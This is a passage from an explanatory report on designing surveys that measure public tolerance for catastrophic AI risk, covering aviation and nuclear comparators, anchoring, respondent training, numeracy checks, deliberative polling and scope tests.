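The 933 Australians mentioned earlier answered with a comparison, and 94% of them expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. They took part in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025, whose technical report the University of Queensland dates to 26 November 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes the other results.

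Half of the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Most respondents (80%) supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority still supported a delay of 50 years. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When they had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. As the government's first priority, 72% chose managing risks over driving innovation.

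The 94% and the 50% seem hard to reconcile. Noetel's article doesn't report how the other half answered the question about a 1% risk, and some may have been unsure. If they all accepted that risk, at least 44% of the sample demanded aviation-level safety but also accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe.

Whether those answers conflict depends on what "as safe as commercial aviation" means. Noetel gives two figures for aviation, a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year. These are consistent, because 150 deaths at that rate imply 4.5 billion passenger journeys a year. But the first measures the risk to one passenger and the second measures total deaths, and neither is the chance of a catastrophe.

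The per-flight figure is the risk to one passenger on one trip. A person who takes two flights a year for 75 years takes 150 flights, so their lifetime risk is 150 in 30 million, or 1 in 200,000. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If each chatbot conversation counted as one, a heavy user could have hundreds a month.

Expected deaths are easier to transfer. If flying kills $D$ people a year and a catastrophe would kill $N$, the annual chance $q$ of a catastrophe with the same average number of deaths is

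$$q = \frac{D}{N}$$

With $D = 150$ and everyone dead ($N$ = 8 billion), $q$ is about 1 in 53 million a year. Over 75 years that comes to 1.4 in a million, so a 1% risk over the same period is about 7,000 times too high to count as "aviation-safe". The answer depends heavily on how many people the catastrophe kills:

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Matching chance per year | Matching chance over 75 years | How many times larger 1% is |
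|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone) | 1 in 53 million | 1.4 in a million | 7,000 |
| 800 million (a tenth of people) | 1 in 5.3 million | 14 in a million | 700 |
| 10 million | 1 in 67,000 | 0.11% | 9 |
| 1 million | 1 in 6,700 | 1.1% | About the same |

If respondents imagined a disaster that kills a million people, they could demand aviation's level of safety and accept a 1% risk without contradicting themselves. The article doesn't define "catastrophic" or give the period the 1% covers, so readers can't tell which row applies.

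Noetel probably calculated his headline figure from expected deaths in this way. He says AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts, but he doesn't show the working. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the lowest catastrophe estimate in his article is 2%. Suppose AI has a 0.38% chance of killing everyone, and the remaining 1.62% is the chance that it kills a tenth of humanity. The expected toll is then about 580,000 deaths a year over 75 years, or roughly 3,900 times the toll from aviation. For the AI experts, who gave a 3% chance of extinction, the same method gives about 28,000 times the aviation toll if their catastrophe estimate is the 12% at the top of his range. Both results are close to his figures.

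Averages also don't show whether deaths are spread over time or happen all at once. Aviation kills a fairly steady number of people each year, and investigators learn from every crash, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. People who are especially averse to irrecoverable losses could therefore reject even a 1.4 in a million risk of extinction.

### Why the same person can give both answers

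Even if respondents did have extinction in mind, the two questions involved different trade-offs. The aviation question, as reported, included no benefit for accepting more risk, so respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with it. The question about a 1% risk included a large benefit, so we shouldn't expect both questions to produce the same number.

If we leave climate change aside and count only years of life among people now alive, we can roughly estimate what the second offer was worth. The average living person has about 40 years left, so extinction would take 40 years from each person and success would add 20. By the formula $p^* = B/(B+L)$, someone who cares only about those years should accept a risk of up to $20/(20+40)$, or 1 in 3. By the same formula, refusing a 1% risk implies a loss more than 99 times the benefit, or over 1,980 years of life for each person alive today. Someone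 who refuses must be counting something else, such as future generations, or rejecting the trade on principle.

The ten-year delay was a different trade again. Suppose waiting ten years has a cost $D_{10}$ and a catastrophe has a cost $L$. Supporting the delay makes sense if

$$D_{10} < (0.05 - 0.005)L$$

which holds whenever the catastrophe is more than about 22 times as bad as the delay. That is a very weak condition if the catastrophe is extinction, so 80% support tells a regulator little about people's thresholds. It certainly doesn't show that they would accept 0.5%, which is about 3,600 times the aviation match for extinction over 75 years. They chose the better of two options that might both have been unacceptable to them.

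Some respondents may have asked for aviation's standards without having a number in mind. Aviation has independent regulators, compulsory testing and investigators who publish what went wrong. Nine in ten respondents said that similar safeguards for AI, such as mandatory safety tests, independent audits and incident reports, would increase their trust. Since so few respondents trusted the companies, the 94% may partly reflect a wish for outside supervision.

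The public's view of flying also differs from its measured risk. AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025) reports a US poll taken after a fatal collision near Washington in January 2025. Roughly six in ten people called flying very or somewhat safe, and about as many said the same of travelling by car or on foot. Per mile, driving is far deadlier than flying on an airline. Someone who thinks the two are equally safe and asks for AI to be "as safe as flying" may want much less safety than airline statistics suggest.

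A surveyor can fix several of these problems by defining the comparator and stating what people would give up for that level of safety. A question might read, "Each year, air crashes kill about 150 people worldwide. Should AI cause no more deaths than that on average, even if this delays new cancer treatments by ten years?" This still measures tolerance for average deaths, not for a single catastrophe. To measure tolerance for a catastrophe, the surveyor has to ask about it directly and use flying only as an aid.

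### Chosen risks and imposed risks

People choose to fly, but they may not have agreed to be exposed to an AI catastrophe. Chauncey Starr, an engineer, concluded in a 1969 article that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones that bring similar benefits. He compared the death rates of various activities with their economic benefits, assuming that society had settled on acceptable levels of risk by trial and error.

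If Starr was right, a survey that marks its scale with voluntary risks could make respondents far more tolerant of AI than one that uses imposed risks. But his factor of 1,000 is shaky because it rests on a few activities and debatable measures of their benefits. Death rates also show what people put up with, which may not be what they approve of.

In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of a US civic organisation and their spouses to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. For each one, participants said whether its present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. They could also say that it would still be acceptable if it were several times riskier. They generally found current risks too high. They accepted more risk from activities that had greater benefits or were voluntary, familiar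 or under their own control.

This result matters for any question that uses a comparator as the answer. A respondent who says that AI should be "as safe as driving" may also think that driving is ten times too dangerous, so the road death rate would overstate the risk they would accept. Asking whether the comparator is safe enough would reveal this. The 1978 format also suggests a better way to ask the main question. A survey could ask "How many times safer or more dangerous than flying could AI be and still be acceptable?" instead of "Should AI be as safe as flying?" Respondents could then choose a level of risk above or below aviation's. But they would have to produce a number, so the usual problems with round figures would still apply.

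To test whether voluntariness matters for AI, a surveyor can mark a voluntary risk on the scale for one randomly assigned group and an involuntary risk of similar probability for another. For example, a single parachute jump in the United States carries a risk of death of roughly 1 in 300,000 on recent figures, about the same as the lifetime risk from lightning. If the group shown the jump accepts a higher risk from AI, the difference comes from the kind of risk shown, not its size.

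### Regulatory limits as reference points

Engineering limits could serve as rungs because somebody has already judged them acceptable, but some regulators rely less on fixed limits than others. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants the risk of core damage kept below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. France is stricter about reactor failure. The UK relies less on fixed numbers and requires operators to reduce risk as far as is economically and technically feasible, so marking a single "nuclear limit" on the British scale would misrepresent how the regulator decides.

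The US commission has itself set a safety goal by comparison with a familiar risk. In 1986 it said that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that people living nearby already face from other accidents. It put that existing risk at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal is 1 in 2 million. For extinction, each person's risk of death equals the chance of the event, so the same goal would allow a 1 in 2 million chance a year. On average that is 4,000 deaths a year worldwide, about 27 times the figure for aviation. Two respondents could both say that AI should be as safe as an industry with an excellent safety record, yet accept risks that differ nearly 30-fold because one had nuclear power in mind and the other aviation.

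The commission's goal is also a good model for a survey question because it states the unit, the people at risk and the fraction. A surveyor could ask whether AI should be allowed to increase people's existing risk of accidental death by a tenth, a hundredth, a thousandth or not at all.

Limits become misleading when the unit changes. The limit on core damage applies to one reactor in one year. The United States has about 90 reactors, and if every one of them only just met the limit, the chance of at least one damaged core in 20 years would be

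$$1-(1-0.0001)^{90 \times 20} \approx 16\%$$

A respondent who sees "1 in 10,000" beside a nuclear label might accept the same figure for an AI catastrophe, although the total allowance for core damage nationwide is about one in six over 20 years. Core damage is also a much smaller event than an AI catastrophe. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island melted much of a reactor's core but caused no deaths that investigators could detect.

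For the AI accident described earlier, which could happen at any time in the next 20 years, every comparator should also cover 20 years:

| Comparator | Published figure | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| An American dies in a road crash | About 1 in 8,500 a year | 1 in 400 |
| One US reactor suffers core damage, at the limit | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 500 |
| One US reactor has a large radioactive release, at the limit | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 50,000 |
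| An asteroid or comet kills a large part of humanity | 1 in 10,000 a century | 1 in 50,000 |
| A person who takes two flights a year dies in a crash | 1 in 30 million per flight | 1 in 750,000 |
| Lightning kills a given American | 1 in 300,000 over a lifetime | About 1 in 1.2 million |

The asteroid figure comes from a 1994 article by the astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison. Since then, sky surveys have found most of the large asteroids near Earth's orbit and ruled out impacts by them for the coming century, so a real questionnaire would need a lower, current estimate. An asteroid impact is still the only comparator in the table whose severity resembles the AI accident's. It also involves no industry, and nobody chooses the risk.

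The table mixes two kinds of probability, which a survey shouldn't do without explanation. The road, flying and lightning figures are one person's chance of dying, while the reactor and asteroid figures are the chance that an event happens. If the AI accident kills one person in ten, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the accident gives each respondent a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in it. Comparing the accident's 1 in 10,000 with a personal risk of 1 in 10,000 would therefore make it look ten times more dangerous to the respondent than it is. It would also obscure the fact that the accident would kill 800 million people. A surveyor who compares the AI accident with personal risks should state both the chance of the accident and the respondent's chance of dying in it.

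A set needs several comparators, spread over the range of the ladder. With only one, respondents learn whether an offer is larger or smaller than that risk but not by how much. Kunreuther and colleagues' finding also suggests describing a few comparators properly instead of listing many briefly. Three or four are probably enough, for example the road crash, the asteroid and the flights, with a sentence on what each involves. None of these covers the bottom of the ladder, where suitable hazards are scarce. A possible substitute is the chance of winning a national lottery's jackpot with one ticket, often around 1 in 50 million, but people associate it with hope, not danger.

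### Anchoring and borrowed approval

The best argument against comparators is that respondents' answers partly reflect which comparators the survey shows. If the marked risks all lie below 1 in 10,000, respondents may treat a higher threshold as reckless, as with any other range of options. This effect could be serious. In the tournament follow-up, the median answer of 1 in 15 million was close to one of the examples on the page, the chance of a newborn becoming president.

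Labels can also affect answers through respondents' feelings about the things they name. Someone who trusts airlines may accept a risk because it is likened to flying, while someone who distrusts nuclear power may reject the same risk because it is likened to a reactor accident. Industries have often used comparisons to win acceptance, telling people who live near a factory that it is less dangerous than their drive to work. A question about AI that uses such a comparison may also sway respondents.

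In 1988, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for managers of chemical plants that ranked risk comparisons by how well the public would receive them. They favoured comparing the same risk at different times or with an official standard, and warned against comparisons with unrelated risks such as driving or smoking. Emilie Roth and colleagues tested this advice in 1990 by asking people to rate the manual's examples, and the ratings didn't follow the predicted order. Researchers therefore have to test comparators on the people they plan to survey, rather than rely on a list of principles to choose them.

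A survey without comparators isn't neutral either. A respondent who can't tell whether 1 in 100,000 is large will look for something to compare it with, and may settle on the survey's first offer, a lottery or a film about robots, without the surveyor knowing which. A scale from 0% to 100% also pushes respondents towards whole numbers. If the survey prints comparators, the surveyor can at least see the influence, and can vary the comparators and measure how the answers change.

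The surveyor needs to vary the range of the comparators and their labels separately, because they cause different errors. To measure anchoring, the surveyor shows one random group comparators from the upper half of the ladder and another group comparators from the lower half. To measure borrowed approval, the surveyor keeps the probabilities the same and changes the labels, for instance from a large release at a reactor to an asteroid impact, provided the two events have the same probability. A further group sees no comparators.

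Runs of coin tosses make a useful control because they involve no industry and no danger. The chance of 10 heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of 20 in a row is about 1 in a million. But for the same reason, coins may not evoke any feeling of risk, which Kunreuther and colleagues thought people needed. If people who see coins set the same thresholds as people who see real hazards, the hazard labels probably have little effect. If the thresholds differ, the hazards may have helped people grasp the numbers or may have brought in attitudes to particular industries. Comparing several hazards at the same probability helps to distinguish these explanations, since better understanding should move thresholds similarly whichever hazard people see.

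If the sample is too small for so many groups, each person can answer twice. They first complete the ladder without comparators, then see their threshold on the scale next to three or four familiar risks and may change it. The second answer may be better informed, or the respondent may just have moved towards the nearest label. The surveyor should publish both answers and show different comparators to different people. If everyone who revises ends up next to a risk they were shown, the revised answers are no more considered than the originals.

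## Teaching, checking and screening respondents

Clear wording, pictures and comparisons with familiar risks make a small probability easier to judge. Some respondents will still misread it, and their thresholds will look much like other respondents'. A surveyor can teach respondents before the first offer and then check that they have understood. It is harder to decide what to do about those who fail, because removing them can change the result.

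### A short training sequence

Economists who study what people would pay for safety have used training for decades. Krupnick, Alberini and colleagues (2002), in *Age, Health and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions*, asked 930 residents of Hamilton, Ontario, what they would pay each year to lower their own risk of dying over the next ten years. Before any question about money, a computer introduced probability with coin tosses and roulette wheels, then with a grid of 1,000 squares in which red squares showed the chance of dying. Respondents then saw two people's grids side by side and said which person had the higher risk and which they would rather be. Those who misidentified the higher risk read another explanation and tried a similar comparison, while anyone who preferred to be the person at higher risk read an explanation and then confirmed or changed their answer.

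Alberini, Cropper and colleagues (2004), in *Does the value of a statistical life vary with age and health*, compared these results with a US survey that used nearly the same questionnaire:

| Share of respondents who | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Got the first comparison wrong | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Were still wrong after an explanation | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Preferred the riskier position at first | 13.0% | 10.8% |
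| Still preferred it when asked to confirm | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The improvement may overstate how much respondents learned, because both questions had only two options. People who guess get half of such questions right, so 12% wrong answers could mean that 24% were guessing. A respondent who read an explanation after choosing the riskier position could also guess that the other option was right. Neither survey had an untrained comparison group, so we can't tell from the results how much the training affected the payments.

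Recognising the larger of two risks is also much easier than valuing risk reductions in proportion to their size. The Canadians would pay C$601 a year on average to reduce their risk by 5 in 1,000, and C$368 to reduce it by 1 in 1,000. The first reduction is five times as large, but they valued it only 1.6 times as much. Respondents who were confident in their answers gave values closer to proportional. Among them, the median payment was 3.3 times as high for the larger reduction in Canada and 8.9 times as high in the US. Alberini and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish either ratio from 5, so the estimates must be very noisy.

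A tolerance survey should therefore ask how much larger one risk is, as well as which is larger. For the AI accident described earlier, the training could run as follows:

1. **Explanation.** "Imagine 100 million equally likely futures. Only one of them will happen. In some of them, a dam bursts."
2. **Practice choice.** "Dam A bursts in 50,000 of the futures and Dam B in 5,000. Which dam is more dangerous, and is it 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 times as dangerous?"
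3. **Feedback.** Everyone sees the answer (Dam A, 10 times) and the reason, including people who were right, since some of them guessed.
4. **Second attempt.** "Dam C bursts in 300 of the futures and Dam D in 30,000." The more dangerous dam now comes second, so nobody can pass by repeating their first answer, and the ratio is 100.

The practice question is about a dam so that opinions about AI don't affect the answers. Its numbers could still anchor later answers, so the surveyor should vary them at random. Krupnick and colleagues took a similar precaution with prices. They told respondents how far mammograms and blood pressure drugs reduce the risk of death, but described the costs only as inexpensive, moderate or expensive. In their pilot work, people found grids of at least 10,000 squares confusing and tended to dismiss the small changes in risk they showed. Anyone planning to use the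 10,000-dot grid should therefore try it on a few dozen people first.

Respondents can also understand a probability without believing it. In the Canadian survey, 20% didn't think the stated risk of death applied to them, and most of them thought their own risk was lower. A respondent who suspects the true chance of an AI accident is far above the stated 1 in 10,000 may reject an offer they would accept if they believed that figure. After the ladder, the surveyor should ask respondents what chance they had in mind when they answered.

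### Measuring numeracy

A comprehension check shows whether someone has understood a particular survey. A numeracy scale measures a more general skill, and surveyors use it mainly to compare groups of respondents. The most widely used scale comes from *General performance on a numeracy scale among highly educated samples* (Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer, 2001). It extended a three-question test whose best-known item is how many heads to expect in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Edward Cokely and colleagues designed the harder Berlin Numeracy Test, published in 2012, to separate educated people who get nearly everything right on the older scale. On the Subjective Numeracy Scale, people answer eight questions about how good they are with numbers and whether they like information in numerical form, without doing any sums.

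| Measure | Sample item, paraphrased | What scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Lipkus scale | The chance of an infection is .0005. How many of 10,000 people will catch it? (Answer: 5) | How people perceive and understand health risks |
| Berlin Numeracy Test | A town has 1,000 people. Of the 500 in the choir, 100 are men. Of the other 500, 300 are men. What is the chance that a randomly chosen man sings in the choir? (Answer: 25%) | Understanding of everyday risks, such as claims about medical treatments |
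| Subjective Numeracy Scale | How good are you at working with fractions? | Scores on the Lipkus scale |

*Measuring Numeracy without a Math Test* reports correlations of 0.63 to 0.68 between the self-rated scale and the Lipkus scale among 703 people at two hospitals. People found the self-rated questions less unpleasant and answered them faster. But at that correlation the scales share less than half of their variation, so self-ratings are adequate for comparing large groups and poor for judging one person. For example, 16% of the trained Americans said after the training that they understood probability poorly, although fewer than 2% had failed the comparison twice.

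Some items on the Lipkus scale closely resemble the ladder's offers, such as one that asks whether 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 is the biggest risk of getting a disease. *A new adaptive testing algorithm for shortening health literacy assessments* (Kandula, Ancker and colleagues, 2011) reports that 78% of Lipkus's sample answered this correctly, but only 55% of patients at clinics in New York did. Nearly half of those patients could therefore misread a ladder written as "1 in x". When the options were 1%, 10% and 5%, 81% of the same patients chose correctly. Many of them could evidently compare risks but were confused by the "1 in x" format, which supports using the same denominator for every offer. If many people fail a check, the surveyor should first consider whether the question is confusing.

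### What happens when a survey drops people who fail

Analysts often delete respondents who fail a check, but in the Canadian survey this made almost no difference. The strictest rule removed the roughly one in six respondents who had preferred the riskier position, failed the comparison twice or rated their own understanding as poor. The average payment for the larger risk reduction fell from C$601 to C$593, and the average for the smaller one rose from C$368 to C$386. The exclusions did not make payments more proportional to the risk reduction either, since the ratio between the two averages fell slightly, from 1.6 to 1.5.

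This is reassuring for that survey, where people who failed happened to offer similar amounts to everyone else, but it doesn't establish a general rule. The survey's prices ran from C$50 to C$1,500, a 30-fold range, whereas the ladder covers a ten-million-fold range, so groups' answers can differ far more. There is also reason to expect a difference in a tolerance survey, because people with low numeracy had lower thresholds in Veldwijk and colleagues' arthritis study.

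People with more education and income also tend to score higher on numeracy, and older people tend to score lower. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch gave 178 people an 18-question test on interpreting medical data. The most educated scored 69 out of 100 on average and the least educated 42. Dropping people who fail such a check would therefore leave a sample that is more educated and richer than the public. The people who remain may also have different interests. Someone with savings and a secure job can expect to gain more from an AI boom than a care worker can, but a catastrophe would threaten both.

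Suppose that 1,000 people complete the ladder and 400 of them fail a comprehension check, a failure rate close to that of the New York patients on the "1 in x" item. To keep the sums simple, everyone's threshold is one of three values:

| Highest chance accepted | Passed the check | Failed the check | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 330 | 60 | 390 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 150 | 120 | 270 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 120 | 220 | 340 |
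| **Median** | **1 in 1,000** | **1 in 100,000** | **1 in 10,000** |

Dropping the 400 people who failed the check raises the median accepted risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A regulator who saw only the second figure would think the public ten times more tolerant than one who saw only the first, although nobody's answers changed. It's unclear which figure is closer to the public's view, because the people who failed may be more cautious than the others or may have misread the offers.

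The usual statistical correction for dropping people who failed is to reweight the sample, counting each remaining person without a degree more heavily until the sample's education levels match the population's. But reweighting by education can change the result only if the remaining education groups answered differently. If graduates and non-graduates who passed both gave the mix of answers in the second column, no education weights could move the median from 1 in 1,000. Reweighting works if people who failed would have answered like people of similar education, age and income who passed. The analyst can't check this after deleting the answers of those who failed.

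Reporting all three medians shows readers the gap between respondents who passed the check and those who failed, but not its cause. To find the cause, the surveyor can give those who failed a new explanation and a new check, then have them repeat the ladder. If their answers now resemble those of the people who passed, the overall median rises to 1 in 1,000, and misunderstanding probably caused the gap. If they pass the new check but still mostly stop at 1 in 100,000, they are probably more cautious, and the surveyor should keep the overall median of 1 in 10,000. However, the extra explanation may also change people's values, for instance by making the accident more vivid. To test for this, the surveyor can give it to a random tenth of those who passed and see whether their thresholds move too.

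Checks also misclassify people. A respondent who understands everything but slips on one question in 20 has a 19% chance of failing at least one of four checks. Someone who understands nothing will pass half of all two-option questions on average by guessing. Offering four options and a second chance reduces both errors. For the headline figure, the best policy is to help respondents who fail, keep them in the sample whether or not they then pass, and publish separate results for those who passed at once, passed after help or never passed.

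### Discussion and expert evidence

Training of this kind takes minutes, but it teaches only what the numbers mean and doesn't help respondents decide how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a delay in curing cancer. To help with that judgment, a surveyor can borrow from deliberative polls, which survey a representative sample, give its members balanced material and time to question experts and each other, and then repeat the survey.

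Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative forum with 319 Americans in November 2025 on glasses with built-in AI. Opposition to glasses that automatically choose what to record rose from 55% to 73%, while the share with no opinion fell from 13% to 4% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). For glasses that ask permission first, the share with no opinion also fell, from 15% to 4%, but the average rating barely changed because the new opinions went in both directions. Deliberation can therefore help people reach a view without pushing the whole group one way. In an earlier Meta forum on chatbots, people who used the technology and people who didn't generally moved closer together (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024).

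In another poll that November, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Participants were wary of medical and financial uses, but open to them if users had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Deliberators asked to judge a 1 in 10,000 risk will probably propose safeguards too, so the moderator may have to repeat that the stated risk already accounts for them.

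Nobody at these events appears to have been asked what probability of catastrophe they would accept. Citizens' assemblies are even less likely to produce such a figure, because their members usually agree on joint recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a panel of about 150 randomly selected Europeans who discussed AI among other topics over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. Such recommendations can guide policy, but they don't show how members' thresholds differ or whether they changed.

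It is also unclear whether the views people form by deliberating are more stable. James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend in 2019 and found that they still differed from a control group in how they voted about a year later. The researchers attributed this to greater political engagement, which doesn't show that participants held the same opinion on each issue for a year. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes a later experiment that also followed people for a year, up to the US midterm elections. A tolerance study would need a similar follow-up, repeating the ladder each time it surveyed respondents.

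Discussion creates a statistical problem too, because members of a group influence one another. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed during discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinions shifted, especially when they justified it well, so one persuasive member can change the answers of a whole group. If 319 people sit in groups of ten and their answers have a correlation of 0.1 within groups, they provide about as much information as 168 people interviewed separately.

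### When information persuades

The Harvard event mentioned earlier shows how easily information can become advocacy. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and a short session with the audience followed. Among the 89 of roughly 180 attendees who completed matching surveys before and after, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

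The shift was largest among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. These groups are tiny, and the event had no control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found no significant link between familiarity and estimates before the talk, so the newcomers hadn't simply started with lower ones. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the paper, think the audience gained clarity, because confidence rose along with the estimates. But effective persuasion also makes people more confident. After an hour in which the only invited speaker argued that the danger is real, newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the audience as a whole.

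Other events have moved opinion the other way. At three Meta forums between 2023 and 2025, covering ten national samples, the share of participants who said that AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by 1 to 12 percentage points. CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises a separate controlled experiment on AI in public decisions, in which support rose after people learned about concrete uses. These results suggest that what people learn at an event helps determine which way their opinions move. They are compatible with Harvard's, because someone can find AI useful and still fear that it will cause extinction.

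A tolerance survey can avoid part of this problem by leaving out arguments about how likely a catastrophe is, since the question supplies the probability. Respondents still need evidence on how bad the accident would be, what the benefits are worth and what happens if society refuses. This evidence can also be slanted, so people who disagree about AI policy should write the material together, and both sides should approve the final text before respondents see it. The text should give the best arguments for and against each option at similar length, and separate facts that both sides accept from claims they dispute. At live sessions, experts from both sides should answer the same questions. The wearables poll did much of this, using panels of competing experts and a briefing vetted by an advisory committee. The surveyor should also disclose who paid for the survey, particularly if the funder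 sells the product.

Even approved material can favour one side by accident. To measure its influence, the surveyor can train everyone in probability but show the arguments to only a random half, varying which side comes first. If people's thresholds depend on which side they read first, they are still responding to the presentation. If thresholds move by the same amount in either order, the arguments themselves have probably changed people's minds, and the surveyor should publish the thresholds with and without the arguments.

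## Testing whether an answer is a considered threshold

Respondents can understand a 1 in 10,000 chance, read balanced arguments and still give a number they would abandon a month later. Six tests can help a surveyor tell such a number from a considered threshold. The examples use the AI accident and the eight-rung ladder described earlier.

| Test | What the surveyor compares | What passing looks like |
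|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Two offers that the ladder skipped, one larger and one smaller than the respondent's limit | The respondent rejects the larger risk and accepts the smaller one |
| Scope | Thresholds for 800 million and 8 million deaths, and for curing most cancers and one rare cancer | The threshold rises when fewer people would die and falls when the system cures less |
| Format invariance | Thresholds in "possible futures" wording and in "1 in x" wording | Group medians match, and each person's two intervals are the same or adjacent |
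| Retest | The same ladder two to six weeks apart | The two intervals are the same or adjacent |
| Counter-offer | Thresholds before and after respondents see what their answer implies and read an argument on each side | The respondent keeps the answer, or revises it and repeats the revised answer at the retest |
| Reasons | The respondent's explanation and the trade in the question | The explanation mentions something gained and something risked |

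Respondents should give their reasons right after the first ladder, before later questions can suggest reasons to them. The counter-offer should come at the end of the first interview because it may change any answer that follows. The full set takes about 20 choices. If respondents are impatient, a surveyor can give everyone the ladder, the ordering test, the reasons question and the retest, and assign the others at random.

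### Ordering

Anyone who accepts a 1 in 100 chance of the accident should also accept 1 in 1,000 in return for the same cures. This holds however they weigh the stakes, so a respondent who accepts the higher risk but rejects the lower one has nearly always misread an offer, answered by mistake or not paid attention.

To detect such failures, the surveyor has to add back some offers that the ladder skipped. A respondent whose limit is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 might see 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 million, in random order and after a few unrelated questions. Respondents at either end of the ladder get two offers from the same side of their limit.

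Someone who answers at random passes both offers a quarter of the time. So if 15% of the sample fails, about 20% may be guessing. Passing shows only that a respondent can tell a larger risk from a smaller one. Someone who would accept any risk that sounds small can pass without having thought about the highest risk they would accept.

### Scope

If the accident kills a hundredth as many people, expected value implies that the highest acceptable chance should rise about a hundredfold, or two rungs. Respondents needn't match that figure, but their thresholds should at least rise.

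Economists worry about scope because people may say they would pay about the same for a small benefit as for a much larger one. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Exxon funded research on whether researchers could use surveys to put a price on damage to nature. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported an experiment with 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. Respondents read about ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds die, and said what they would pay for covers to keep the birds out. The covers would save 2,000 birds a year in one version, 20,000 in another and 200,000 in a third. The average stated amounts were $80, $78 and $88, respectively, and the median was $25 in all three.

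A hundredfold increase in the number of birds therefore raised the average by a tenth, well within the margin of error. Desvousges and colleagues found no significant difference in most of their statistical models, though two comparisons involving 200,000 birds came close to significance. A larger sample might have confirmed a small increase, but $88 would still hardly be a sensible response to saving 100 times as many birds, unless people cared very little about the additional ones.

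Critics pointed out that the questionnaire also described the deaths as a share of all the birds on the migration route, from "much less than 1%" to about 2%. Respondents who went by the share may have seen three small problems of similar size. A tolerance survey should therefore state severity both ways, for example as 8 million deaths and as one in every 1,000 people alive. The birds study also doesn't represent the whole field. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to critics of the method, counts more than 30 scope tests that used separate samples.

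Small probabilities cause a similar problem. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys about paying for lower health risks in 1999 and found that most had designs too poor to show whether payments depended on the size of the reduction. They also repeated a published survey whose results had looked plausible, and found how insensitive to probability such answers could be. A believable average is therefore no evidence that respondents used the probability. (Their later work with Phaedra Corso, described above, suggests that a good picture can fix part of this.)

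The birds study was a between-person test, since each respondent saw only one number of birds. In a within-person test, the same respondent answers for two or more numbers. The within-person test is easier to pass because the second question shows respondents what has changed. They may not know what 2,000 birds are worth and still know that 200,000 are worth more. Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to price small and large quantities of groceries such as toilet paper and tuna. As Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec recount in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), the difference in price was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both quantities as when different people priced each one.

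Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers on the birds study, argued in the 2010 edition that between-person tests are harder than choosing in a shop, because shoppers can see the alternatives side by side. That is a fair defence of respondents who fail. But regulators still need the between-person test, because they will use the number from a survey that described one particular accident, and only this test shows whether a different accident would have produced a different number.

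One design provides both tests. The surveyor asks each respondent about the accident with 800 million deaths and the one with 8 million, in random order. Comparing first answers between the two order groups gives the between-person test, and comparing each person's two answers gives the within-person test. If thresholds have a standard deviation of two rungs, about 63 people in each group give an 80% chance of detecting that the difference between the groups' average thresholds is a full rung smaller than predicted.

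Suppose the first answers have nearly the same median in both groups, but most people raise their threshold when the death toll falls. Respondents then know which way severity should move their answer, but severity had little influence on their first number. If respondents keep the same threshold even when the death toll falls, some may be ignoring severity, while others may object to imposing any such risk. Their written reasons can help tell these groups apart.

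Researchers still disagree about how much answers must change to pass this kind of test. In 1993, an expert panel convened by a US government agency said it would judge a survey unreliable if its answers showed "inadequate responsiveness" to the size of the damage. More than 20 years later, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, were still arguing with Desvousges and his co-authors over what counts as adequate. For tolerance surveys, it is better to publish the size of the change next to the predicted change than to declare a pass because the difference is statistically significant.

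### Format invariance

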